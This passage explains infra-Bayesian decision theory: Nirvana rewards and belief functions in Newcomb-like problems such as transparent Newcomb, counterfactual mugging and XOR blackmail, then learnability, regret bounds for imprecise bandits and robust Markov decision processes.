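The environments can also be defined to depend explicitly on the policy. Kosoy and Appel prove that any suitable set of policy-dependent environments has a corresponding belief function, and that the maximin rule selects the same policies under both. If the set contains only one environment, the agent does exactly what updateless decision theory recommends.

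A set is suitable if changing what the policy does in the distant future has little effect on what happens now. This condition allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box in each of the next 100 rounds. It rules out a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will one-box for ever, because a change in the agent's plans for round one billion could then empty the box today. Kosoy and Appel use the condition to prove that a best policy exists.

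In many problems, a designer can convert either description into the other. Removing every affine measure that involves Nirvana turns the set of environments into a belief function, and adding Nirvana in the right places turns the belief function back into environments. The second conversion is harder when a false prediction can keep the agent out of the situation in which it would have proved the prediction wrong. This can happen with a perfect predictor if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Kosoy and Appel handle such cases by letting Nirvana have an infinitely small probability.

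### Whether the reward is an arbitrary device

One reader of Kosoy and Appel's work called Nirvana an artificial intervention. A designer assigns an infinite value to the unwanted cases, so they don't affect the minimum. The reader asked why the designer doesn't simply cross those cases out, and suspected that the theory's conclusions are only what the designer put in.

Belief functions rule out the cases in which the prediction is false. Which cases those are depends on the policy, because each environment is a false prediction for one policy and a correct prediction for another. The designer therefore can't rule them out by deleting an environment from the set. Deleting the environment built for two-boxing, for example, would remove the only correct prediction about two-boxers. Nirvana rules out different cases for different policies, using environments that respond only to actions.

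Appel gave a stronger answer in 2021, after finding that the reward follows from the ordinary rules of the theory. He started from a hypothesis that describes the world from outside, as a set of probability distributions over everything that happens, including what the agent does. To evaluate an action, the agent updates each distribution on the event that it takes that action. This update requires a utility for the histories in which the agent does something else. When an agent updates on an ordinary observation, the histories it rules out keep the utility they would have had. When it compares its own actions, however, it doesn't care what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it needs a neutral value instead.

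Using 0 causes the same trouble as in the warning-light example, where the environment that gave the observation a low probability had the smallest numbers and so determined the choice. Using 1 avoids this. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, one distribution gives the action a probability of 0.2, and another gives it 0.8. If the action leads to utility u under the first distribution and v under the second, its values are 0.8 + 0.2u and 0.2 + 0.8v, and the minimum usually comes from the second distribution. This is desirable because the distribution that makes the action more likely is more informative about what happens when the agent takes it.

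If a distribution gives an action no probability, the action's value under it is 1, the highest possible. This has the same effect as Nirvana, without an added reward. In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis contains one distribution in which the agent one-boxes and finds the million, with utility 0.9, and another in which it two-boxes and finds a thousand, with utility 0.1. Under these two distributions, updating on one-boxing gives values of 0.9 and 1, and updating on two-boxing gives 1 and 0.1. The worst case is 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

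The same argument explains why there are two versions. A contradiction leaves the agent with an empty set of possibilities, and mathematicians define the minimum over an empty set as infinity. A contradiction is therefore worth infinity if the theory allows utilities of any size, or 1 if it caps utilities at 1. Appel attributed much of the awkwardness of the 2020 posts to combining an infinite reward with utilities between 0 and 1.

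Appel also pointed out that some earlier decision theories produce similar behaviour. In modal decision theory, an agent chooses by searching for proofs about its own actions, and if it proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action.

### The danger of predicting oneself

An agent that gets the highest utility for contradicting a prediction may be tempted to act unpredictably. Appel examined this with the cosmic ray problem, a standard challenge to evidential decision theory. An agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it go the opposite way to what it intended and damages its later decisions, which gives a utility of 0. If an evidential agent is nearly certain it will go left, it may conclude that going right would be a sign of a cosmic ray. It then goes left, which makes its prediction come true.

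With Appel's update, the result depends on what the hypothesis says about the agent's own choice.

| Hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution: left 99.9% of the time, otherwise right because of a ray | 0.4006 | 0.999 |
| Two distributions: certainly left, or certainly right with a ray | 0.4 | 0 |
| Two distributions: the agent intends left or intends right, and a ray reverses it 0.1% of the time | 0.4006 | 0.5005 |

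Under the single distribution, the agent goes right only because it was so unlikely to go right. This is a bad reason to act. As Appel noted, an agent's confidence that it won't launch nuclear weapons shouldn't lead it to launch them. The other two hypotheses leave the agent's choice open and give sensible answers. The agent goes left if going right causes the cosmic ray, and goes right if the ray is a rare accident whichever way it goes.

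Appel concluded that an agent should have Knightian uncertainty about its own actions, and that for each action its set of distributions should include at least one in which that action is likely. His reason, apart from getting the right answers, was that an agent can look at its own prediction of what it will do and then do something else, so it cannot reliably predict its choice. A set of distributions without weights is meant to represent this kind of uncertainty.

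### Contradictions instead of rewards

Gelb's more recent account, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, drops the imaginary reward. It uses *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing probability represents the chance of a logical contradiction. The agent tries to minimise its largest expected loss. Missing probability adds nothing to that loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome. In terms of utilities between 0 and 1, a contribution with a fifth of its probability missing is an affine measure with a scale of 0.8 and a constant of 0.2.

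Gelb models a repeated predictor problem with a state that records the predicted policy and the observations so far. The predicted policy is completely uncertain at first and becomes so again after each round. If the agent acts as predicted, the problem's probabilities determine the next observation; otherwise, the process stops in a contradiction.

For Newcomb's problem, she gives the million a loss of 0 and the thousand a loss of 1. One-boxing has a loss of 0 if the predictor expected it. If the predictor expected two-boxing, there is a contradiction, which also counts as 0, so the largest loss from one-boxing is 0. The largest loss from two-boxing is 1. The model is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxers find a full box and two-boxers find an empty one, like the earlier environment MATCH.

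Together, Appel and Gelb show that Nirvana isn't an arbitrary addition for someone who already accepts taking the minimum and updating on one's own action. They don't fully answer the reader's suspicion that the method only returns what the designer put in. The construction starts from a policy-dependent environment, so the designer must still decide what depends on the policy, as in the smoking example. Kosoy and Appel admitted that solving the standard puzzles this way assumes the right hypothesis, and said they were more interested in whether an agent could learn it.

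A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* similarly complained that the procedure seemed to be evidential decision theory with no credence in worlds where the predictor is wrong, disguised by Nirvana. The reply was that the comparison holds for Newcomb's problem, but the two theories behave differently elsewhere. Gelb's examples support this. In one, an evidential agent pays a blackmailer because paying is evidence that its house is fine, while an infra-Bayesian agent refuses and does better on average.

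### The mirror version

Nirvana works because rewarding a false prediction keeps the environment that made it from being the worst case. The same trick should therefore work in reverse, with an agent that considers only the best case and an infinite penalty for false predictions. Shah had proposed this change when Kosoy agreed that best-case reasoning could one-box too. Appel initially warned against the penalty because he thought Shah was combining it with worst-case reasoning, which would make every policy equally bad.

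| Rule | Result of a false prediction | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Infinite reward | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| Best case | Infinite penalty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-box |
| Worst case | Infinite penalty | −∞ | −∞ | Tie |
| Best case | Infinite reward | ∞ | ∞ | Tie |

So pessimism doesn't explain why the agent one-boxes. The worst case matters when the agent is uncertain about something besides its own policy. With the small prizes again, suppose the predictor is right about two-boxers half the time and about one-boxers somewhere between half the time and always. Two-boxing is then worth 6 on average, and one-boxing between 5 and 10. Under the worst-case rule the agent two-boxes and guarantees itself an average of 6, while under the best-case rule it one-boxes because it could average 10, though it may average only 5.

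Rules that depend on both the best and worst cases can't use either device. Under the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the two, an infinite reward makes every policy's best case infinitely good, and an infinite penalty makes every policy's worst case infinitely bad. An agent with such a rule can instead use a belief function without Nirvana. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, each policy then has only one possible outcome, so the agent one-boxes whatever weights it gives the best and worst cases.

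## Predictions about situations that never arise

The Nirvana reward protects an agent from a false prediction only if the agent gets a chance to act against that prediction. In Newcomb's problem it always does, because it must choose between one box and two whatever the prediction. But a predictor can act on its prediction of what the agent would do in some situation and so keep that situation from arising. The agent may then never get a chance to show that the prediction was false.

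### Transparent Newcomb

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent looks at both boxes and then chooses. An agent that takes only the large box gives up $1,000 that it can see, but only agents willing to do this ever see the large box full.

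A policy now has to cover two cases, a full large box and an empty one, so there are four policies. The Nirvana construction gives one environment for each policy. Two of these environments share a column below because the large box is always full in both and they behave identically.

| Policy | Built for one-boxing if full | Built for two-boxing if full, one-boxing if empty | Built for always two-boxing | Lowest value |
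|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| Always two-box | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The problem arises in the environment built for always two-boxing, where the agent sees an empty large box. An agent with the second policy takes both boxes, as the environment predicted, and collects $1,000. It would contradict the prediction if it saw a full box, but it never sees one. Even an infinite reward for contradicting the prediction doesn't raise the policy's expected utility here, because the agent has no chance of receiving it.

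The maximin rule therefore requires taking both boxes if the large one is empty, but allows either choice if it is full. An agent following the rule could adopt either the second policy, which yields $1,000,000 when the predictor is right about the agent, or the fourth, which yields $1,000.

### When the predictor sometimes slips

Now suppose that an environment that expects two-boxing on a full box shows a full box 1% of the time anyway. Let N be the value of Nirvana in dollars. In the environment built for always two-boxing, an agent that one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty averages

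0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × N = 990 + 0.01N.

If N is infinite, this average is infinite too, so the false prediction is no longer the worst case and the agent is guaranteed $1,000,000. One-boxing on a full box is now clearly better, because an agent that always two-boxes averages $11,000 in the same environment, collecting $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where the box is full.

If Nirvana has a finite reward N, the agent makes the right choice when N is more than $1,001,000, the amount it could get by taking both boxes when the large one is full. If N equals that amount, the tie remains. But the guarantee reaches the full $1,000,000 only if 990 + 0.01N is at least 1,000,000, so N must be at least $99,901,000, or about $100 million. Between these two values, the agent picks the right policy but undervalues the game. For example, if N were $2 million, the guarantee would be $20,990, so the agent would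 give up its turn for a sure $50,000.

If the environment shows a full box with probability q instead of 1%, the guarantee reaches the full million only if

N ≥ 1,000 + 999,000/q.

If the predictor errs once in a million games, N has to be about $999 billion. The required reward increases with the predictor's accuracy, and no reward is large enough when q is 0.

Repeating the game helps, as it did with the predictor that rarely made its request. Suppose Nirvana pays $1,000,000 in the current round and every later one, and q is 1%. An agent that one-boxes on every full box can then lose at most about $99 million to false predictions, however long the game lasts. Over 10,000 rounds, it is guaranteed an average of about $990,000 a round.

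Appel later described this trade-off in general terms. Let Nirvana be worth 1, and let ordinary utilities run from 0 to some smaller number x. False predictions can't lower any policy's guarantee if, for each of them,

chance of contradicting it ≥ x × (difference it makes to what happens).

The difference between the false prediction and a correct one is measured here as the largest gap between their probabilities for any single event. In the example with the 1% slip, the chance is 0.01 and the difference is 1, so x can be at most 0.01. Nirvana must then be worth at least 100 times the best ordinary payoff, which agrees with the figure of about $100 million.

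Appel illustrates this with an agent that has died and is being judged by the Egyptian god Anubis. The verdict depends entirely on Anubis's prediction of what the agent would do in a very unlikely situation in the afterlife. If the prediction is false, the agent will probably be devoured before it can prove him wrong. The agent could stop worrying about a false prediction if its behavior in such an unlikely situation affected the verdict only slightly, or if it valued Nirvana far more than anything the verdict could give it.

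### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

| Policy | Built for paying | Built for refusing | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $4,950 | N/2 | $4,950 if N is at least $9,900 |
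| Refuse | $5,000 + N/2 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that pays loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 half the time, for an average of $4,950. If the environment wrongly predicts a refusal, the agent receives nothing on tails, but on heads it is asked to pay, does so and reaches Nirvana. An agent following the maximin rule therefore pays. A Nirvana reward of $9,900, less than the $10,000 prize, is enough.

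Once the coin has landed heads, paying can only cost the agent $100. An agent that considered only what could still happen would refuse. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value of the tails branch in its constants, so an infra-Bayesian agent still pays.

If the coin were biased so that the predictor asked for money only 1% of the time, an agent that pays when asked would average $9,899, but Nirvana would have to be worth $989,900 to guarantee that amount. If the predictor never asked and still paid out according to what the agent would have done, the agent could never expose a false prediction and would have the same problem as in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor.

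### XOR blackmail

The next puzzle is named after "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true. Suppose an agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict the agent perfectly. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains all this.

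An evidential agent pays. After receiving the letter, it can infer from paying that the house is fine and from refusing that the house has termites, so it compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. But paying doesn't remove any termites, and the maximin rule gives a different answer when applied to whole policies.

| Policy | Built for paying | Built for refusing | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
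| Pay | −$10,990 | 0.01N | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | 0.99N − $10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

Agents that pay and agents that refuse both lose an average of $10,000 to termites. A payer also receives the letter whenever its house has no termites, which costs it another $990 on average, so the agent refuses to pay. These results hold for any N of at least 0, where 0 is the value of having no termites and paying nothing.

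A refuser gets the letter only 1% of the time. That rarity does no harm here, because a blackmailer who mistakes a refuser for a payer sends the letter far more often, which gives the refuser more chances to prove him wrong.

Kosoy and Appel use this difference to explain when perfect predictors cause trouble. Sometimes an agent can prevent a bad situation only by being willing to act in a way that would make it worse. Suppose a simpler blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay. If he correctly predicts that an agent will refuse, he doesn't threaten it. If he wrongly predicts that the agent will pay, he threatens it, and the agent's refusal contradicts his prediction and sends the agent to Nirvana.

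In transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to see the full box and still leave the $1,000 behind. The agent therefore has to make a good situation slightly worse to make it possible. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take the $1,000, it leaves the box empty, and the agent loses its only chance to show that it would have left the money.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal problems

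Kosoy and Appel classify hypotheses by how much the agent's policy can affect what happens. A hypothesis is *causal* if it comes from a set of ordinary environments, so the policy affects what happens only through the actions the agent takes. Ellsberg's urn and the slot machines are causal problems.

A hypothesis is *pseudocausal* if what happens can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have probability zero. More exactly, if a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, and a second policy leads to the same actions in every history that the distribution makes possible, then the distribution must also be possible under the second policy. The ordinary Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail all meet this condition.

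An *acausal* hypothesis doesn't have to satisfy pseudocausality. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is an example. An agent that always two-boxes is certain to find the large box empty and take both boxes. An agent that one-boxes only when the large box is full would act the same way in that history, so pseudocausality requires the history to be possible for this agent too, but a perfect predictor rules it out. Adding the history anyway, to make the problem pseudocausal, brings back the tie at $1,000.

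If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, transparent Newcomb is pseudocausal, at least when Nirvana's reward is infinite. If the reward is 1, the condition is stricter, because a false prediction must never leave the agent worse off than a correct one. A predictor that is wrong 1% of the time can fail to meet this condition.

Appel (2021) describes the classes by what the agent is uncertain about. In a causal problem, it is uncertain about a rule that gives a response to any action. In a pseudocausal problem, it is uncertain about a destiny, meaning a complete history that already includes its own actions. The agent influences the world by acting so that bad destinies would be contradictory. In an acausal problem, each destiny also has a label giving the agent's whole policy, and predictors can read the label. Removing the labels turns an acausal problem into a pseudocausal one, because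 the predictors can then be wrong about the agent.

He also proved that any sufficiently well-behaved model in which the world changes step by step in response to the agent's actions is pseudocausal, even if some actions lead to contradictions. To represent an acausal problem, the model also has to let the agent's policy determine the world's starting state.

### An infinitely small chance

Suppose Nirvana has infinite value and the chance of a slip, q, shrinks toward 0. For an agent that one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty, the environment built for always two-boxing has infinite value as long as q is above 0, but is worth only $1,000 at q = 0.

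This jump can affect even an agent that knows the predictor is imperfect. Suppose it knows that q is above 0 and no higher than 1%. A credal set has to include its boundary, so a designer who completes the set of environments in the usual way adds the one with q = 0, which brings back the tie.

Kosoy and Appel remove the jump by recording whether each history that ends in Nirvana is possible, separately from its probability. A history can then be possible even if its probability is 0, which they write as 0⁺ and treat as infinitely small but not zero. Any possible route to Nirvana makes an environment infinitely good for the agent. As q shrinks, the environment now approaches one in which the large box is empty with probability 1 and full with probability 0⁺. An agent that would one-box on seeing a full box has infinite expected utility there, so in its worst case the prediction is correct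 and it is guaranteed $1 million. An agent that always two-boxes still gets $1,000.

With this change, Kosoy and Appel can translate every acausal hypothesis into a set of environments and recover the original by removing Nirvana. But the repair works only if the reward is infinite, because a finite reward with an infinitely small probability adds nothing to the average. A designer who prefers to cap Nirvana at 1 needs a different repair.

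One option is to replace the environments with a belief function, which directly assigns the million to the agent that one-boxes on a full box. Another is to make the agent's actions slightly unreliable by adding a device that reverses its intended action with a small probability ε. The predictor knows when this will happen. If it expects the agent to intend two-boxing, it fills the large box whenever the device is about to reverse the action. In those cases, an agent that intends to one-box on a full box sees a full box. The device makes it take both boxes, but it still reaches Nirvana because its intention contradicts the prediction. But if the reward is finite, ε has to be large enough, for the same reason that q does.

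### Whether the limit is fair

The tie is a problem only if the agent ought to leave the $1,000 behind. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains that the two best-known decision theories, causal and evidential, both recommend two-boxing, and so taking the $1,000, when the boxes are transparent. The causal argument is the same as before. The evidential argument for one-boxing no longer applies, because the agent can already see what the large box holds and its choice gives no further evidence about the contents. Evidential agents, who tend to end up rich in the ordinary problem, therefore tend to end up poor in this one.

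Greene traces the transparent problem to Gibbard and Harper, who described a player who takes the contents of the opaque box first and then decides whether to take the thousand as well. He also notes that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who one-box in such cases "insane".

Greene defends theories that judge a way of deciding by how well its users do. He thinks the two sides of the dispute disagree about which of two experiments to run. In one, the experimenter varies only the act and holds the prediction fixed, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more. In the other, the experimenter varies the decision theory that people use and lets the predictor respond. People whose theory tells them to one-box then tend to get $1 million, whether or not the boxes are transparent.

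Infra-Bayesians have chosen the second experiment, since they compare whole policies and let the predictor respond to them. The tie is a failure by their standard, because one of the tied policies earns a thousand times as much as the other. A causal decision theorist would instead object that the agent may leave the $1,000 behind.

A related argument is based on commitment. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recalls in a blog post about teaching Newcomb's problem (*Posts on: Decision Theory*) that few of the students who favoured one-boxing were evidential decision theorists. These one-boxers argued that committing to one-boxing makes the predictor likely to provide the million, and many of them agreed that this also supports one-boxing when the boxes are transparent.

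Schwarz is a two-boxer, but he considers it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself before the prediction should do so, by which he means turning her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan instead of making a decision. Philosophers disagree about what a person should do if she never committed herself and is now looking at the boxes. A designer who builds an agent before the predictor examines it is like the person who can still commit, so has good reason to want an agent that one-boxes when it sees that the box is full, even if two-boxing is rational for a person who is already looking at a full box.

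Kosoy's defence of the limit is about learning. A reader had suggested that infra-Bayesianism deals with the statistics of an environment instead of its inner workings, and that solving transparent Newcomb would require a better account of uncertainty about logic. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that the hypotheses reflect the structure of predictor problems, so an agent should be able to learn them from much less data than trial and error would take. The reader replied that the theory still needed awkward changes to handle transparent Newcomb, and that it seemed to be about finding actions that do well across a probability distribution, when it should be about finding what logically causes the agent's program to succeed. Kosoy partly agreed, since an agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn and can't be a system of logical relationships given to it.

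This is a reasonable defence if the agent has always planned to take both boxes and has only seen the large one empty. Its record would look the same whether the predictor never filled the large box for anyone, filled it only for agents that would one-box on seeing it full, or filled it only for agents that would one-box on seeing it empty. These possibilities call for different policies, and nothing the agent has observed favours one over another.

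The defence is weaker if the game is repeated and the agent can vary its plans. In some rounds the agent could plan to one-box only if the large box is full, and in others to always two-box. A perfect predictor would fill the large box only in the rounds with the first plan, and an agent that kept a record of its plans could notice this pattern. But a pseudocausal hypothesis can't express it. If the hypothesis allows an empty box when the agent plans to always two-box, it must also allow one when the agent plans to one-box only on a full box, because the agent would take both boxes on seeing an empty one under either plan.

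If the predictor sometimes errs, the agent doesn't need to discover this pattern. False predictions can cost it the million in only about 1/q rounds, a small loss over a much longer game. With a finite reward, the limit therefore matters most when the predictor is so accurate that the agent can't expect to see a single error.

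## Learning from experience, and what caution costs

Some early mistakes, including losses from false predictions, matter little to an agent that plays a game thousands of times, provided it does well afterwards. Whether it can do well depends on how its designer divided the possibilities into hypotheses. A maximin agent whose only hypothesis is one wide set of possibilities may never learn anything useful, but if the designer gives it many narrower sets, it can find out which of them it can rely on.

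### One set or many

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each coin flip it guesses correctly. It can learn to guess well if the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, but not if the bias can change arbitrarily before every flip.

Even when the coin's bias is fixed, the maximin rule gives the agent no reason to learn if all the possible biases are in one unweighted set. The worst case is then a fair coin, on which every way of guessing earns 1/2. An agent that ignores the flips and guesses by tossing its own coin guarantees itself 1/2, the same as an agent that learns from them. To make learning worthwhile, the designer has to treat each bias as a separate hypothesis and require the agent to do well under all of them.

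A hypothesis can also be a set of probability distributions. For example, the chance of heads might always be between 0.6 and 0.8 but change unpredictably within that range. Always guessing heads then has at least a 0.6 chance of being right on each flip. An agent can learn to rely on this range without ever knowing the chance of heads on a particular flip.

To define learning for such hypotheses, let V(E) be the highest expected utility that any policy guarantees over a set E. The regret of a policy π against E is

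V(E) − min { EU(π, e) : e ∈ E }.

Suppose that a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where γ is below 1, and that utility is scaled to be an average per step. A class of sets is *learnable* if there are policies, one for each γ, whose regret against every set in the class approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The agent's effective horizon is about 100 steps when γ = 0.99 and about 10,000 when γ = 0.9999, so a fixed period of exploration reduces its utility less as γ approaches 1.

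If the true environment belongs to E, the agent's expected utility is at least V(E) minus its regret. So as the future is discounted less, the agent does at least as well as if it had known from the start that E contained the true environment and had applied the maximin rule to E. The true environment may belong to several sets in the class, and Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the agent then does at least about as well as the highest guarantee among those sets. The agent can therefore benefit when the environment is better than the worst case, even though it assumes the worst within each set.

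The coin with a changing bias shows why learnability isn't enough. If every possible sequence of flips is a separate hypothesis, each has a guarantee of 1, but the class isn't learnable, because for any way of guessing there is a sequence on which the agent is right at most half the time. If a single hypothesis contains all the sequences, the class is learnable, but only because the guarantee V(E) is 1/2, which the agent can get by tossing its own coin. A useful class has to be learnable and also contain true hypotheses with high guarantees.

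Kosoy proved an earlier version of the guarantee, for prediction without actions, in *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017). An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions. Given a countable list of such models, her method produces forecasts that come to agree with every listed model containing the true distribution. The 2020 posts extended the idea to agents that act, and Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* restates the theory for credal sets.

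According to Gelb's account, if a countable class of sets is learnable and the prior gives every set in it some weight, an agent that chooses the best policy under that prior learns the class. The best policy has the lowest average regret under the prior, so its average must approach 0 if any other policy's does. Regret is never negative, so the regret against a set with prior weight w is at most the average divided by w. For example, if the average is 0.001, the regret against a set with weight 0.01 is at most 0.1.

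### Slot machines and traps

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a short proof that an agent can learn any class of hypotheses that give each arm of a slot machine its own set of possible distributions. The agent usually plays the arm with the best average so far. It tries the others less and less often but never stops trying them.

An adversary can't defeat this policy by making a bad arm look good for a while. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability of at least 0.6 on each pull, and nothing limits arm 2. The adversary lets arm 2 give a reward of 1 on each of the first 1,000 pulls and nothing after that. The agent stays with arm 2 until the arm's average reward has fallen to about 0.6, which takes another 667 pulls. Over those 1,667 pulls, the agent has still averaged about 0.6, as much as arm 1 guaranteed.

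This casts doubt on the advice for the interval bandit, where the maximin agent stayed with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept paying more. That agent had only one set of possible environments. If it also had separate hypotheses such as "arm 1 always pays with a probability of at least 0.65", it could switch to arm 1 for as long as the higher rewards lasted. If an adversary then made arm 1 worse, the agent would return to arm 2 and lose little reward over a long game.

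The argument fails if a mistake has permanent consequences. Suppose the agent's first action is to choose between two doors. One leads to heaven, where it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to hell, where it gets 0. Heaven is behind the left door in the first environment and behind the right door in the second. An agent that goes left with probability q has a regret of 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. Its regret is therefore at least 1/2 in one of them, however patient it is, so no policy learns this class of environments.

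An action with irrevocable consequences is a *trap*. Traps are a problem for ordinary learning theory too, and infra-Bayesianism wasn't designed to solve that problem. Kosoy's general result about learnable classes covers hypotheses with finitely many hidden states. It excludes traps, including actions that could kill the agent, by assuming that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does within the limits of the hypothesis.

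### How fast an agent can learn

Learnability puts no limit on how long learning takes, so researchers also look for bounds on total regret after a given number of rounds. For an ordinary slot machine problem with K arms and N pulls, the best algorithms have a total regret of order √(KN), and no algorithm can improve on that order in general. The average regret per pull is of order √(K/N), so halving it takes four times as many pulls.

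In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved bounds for slot machines in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set, and the adversary can choose a different distribution from that set on every pull. Her algorithm extends a standard one that plays the arm with the highest plausible value. The agent is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the environment will do under it. If its optimism is wrong, disappointing results help rule the hypothesis out.

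Her bound requires a linear structure. Each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space. A hypothesis and an arm together determine W linear equations, and the arm's credal set contains the distributions that satisfy them. Two more numbers describe the geometry of these sets. One, s, is small when a credal set meets the boundary of the space of distributions at a shallow angle, and the other, R, is large when the equations are badly conditioned. Appel and Kosoy later improved the dependence on Z and proved a bound for problems that unfold in episodes. The table gives the order of the total regret after T rounds or episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors.

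| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines with linear structure | Z² (1/s + 1) R √(WT) | Z (1/s + 1) R √(WT) |
| Episodes with H steps, S states and A actions | H² (SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | H √(S³AT) |

For a hypothesis space with ten dimensions, the slot-machine bound falls by a factor of ten. It doesn't depend on the number of arms or outcomes, which can be very large. The bound for episodes improves on the earlier one only in very long runs. One factor of H in the earlier bound comes from a different limit on rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller than the earlier one only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes.

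Appel and Kosoy also ask which classes an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, meaning that total regret grows no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1. The answer depends on the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which roughly measures how much regret the agent may have to accept under hypotheses that it can't yet distinguish from its current forecast. The parameter ε measures how large a discrepancy can go unnoticed.

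The agent can learn at such a rate if it can forecast well enough and the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The bounds don't determine the exact rate. When the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for example, the method has regret of order T^(3/4), not counting the regret that forecasting adds, while the lower bound rules out only regret that grows more slowly than T^(1/2).

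Appel and Kosoy's agent makes forecasts by simulating a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the agent's forecasts whenever they violate the hypothesis. The agent sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The forecasts can't keep violating a true hypothesis, because its bettor would keep winning and eventually own more than that total.

The market also needs a bettor who profits when the forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose an arm's reward is at least 0.7 according to a true hypothesis, and the actual reward is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent could keep playing the arm for a reward it doesn't get. An ordinary Bayesian doesn't have this problem, because a forecast that matches a precise true hypothesis can't overestimate the reward.

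These results show how much experience is enough, but not that a computer could process it in a reasonable time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for episodes isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could have regret proportional to √T. An efficient algorithm exists for a related kind of two-player game, but it has to see the opponent's actions. The equivalent here would be seeing which distribution outcomes are drawn from, which an agent usually can't do.

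### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers and computer scientists have long used worst-case planning in *robust Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. In a robust one, they determine only a set of distributions, and an imagined opponent can choose from this set at every step. A planner can then compute the best policy by working backwards from the end, as Epstein and Schneider's agent does with a rectangular set.

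Most work on learning in these processes aims to move an agent safely from a simulator to the real world. Suppose a simulated robot slips on 10% of its steps. The designer allows for a real slip rate between 5% and 15% and trains the robot to cope with that range. The designer chooses how wide the range is, and the data come from the simulator, whose 10% rate is at the centre. If the robot slips on 40% of its steps on the real floor, the training doesn't guarantee that it will cope.

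Appel and Kosoy drop both restrictions. Their sets can have any convex shape, and the agent learns by acting in the real environment, without knowing at first which sets describe it. In one of their examples, a household robot can learn fixed probabilities for its own movements and for the objects it handles, but only limits on what the people around it might do, because their behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them.

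Regret here is the shortfall from the best guarantee, not from the policy that would have done best in hindsight. In some robust decision processes, any agent's regret in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so no useful bound on it is possible. The agent therefore has a more modest target than in an ordinary slot-machine problem, where the best arm in hindsight is a standard comparison.

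### What low regret allows

An agent can meet the regret guarantee and still behave foolishly in an environment that none of its hypotheses describes closely. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that touches a hot stove. Suppose the agent loses 3 on a day of bad luck and 1 when it touches the stove, and each of its hypotheses only limits the chance of bad luck on a single day. The agent touches the stove every day as long as good and bad days have strictly alternated since the start, and otherwise never touches it.

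This policy has low regret against every hypothesis. If the chance of bad luck is always below 1, the alternation almost certainly breaks down soon. If bad luck can be certain, the worst case is bad luck every day, with a daily loss of 3, while alternating luck plus a burnt hand gives an average loss of only 2.5. An adversary that could make bad luck certain would therefore have no reason to trick the agent into touching the stove. But if good and bad days really do alternate, the agent burns itself every day.

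Adding the hypothesis "every second day is good" removes the problem. A sensible policy then loses at most 1.5 a day, and the stove-toucher's policy loses 2.5, so its regret is 1. A hypothesis can help without describing the world exactly. Suppose bad luck comes on days whose number isn't divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. No hypothesis with finitely many states and precise probabilities reproduces this pattern, but it is still true that every fourth and every ninth day is good. Under that rougher hypothesis, a sensible agent loses at most 2 a day, while an agent that touches the stove whenever it sees the pattern loses about 2.8.

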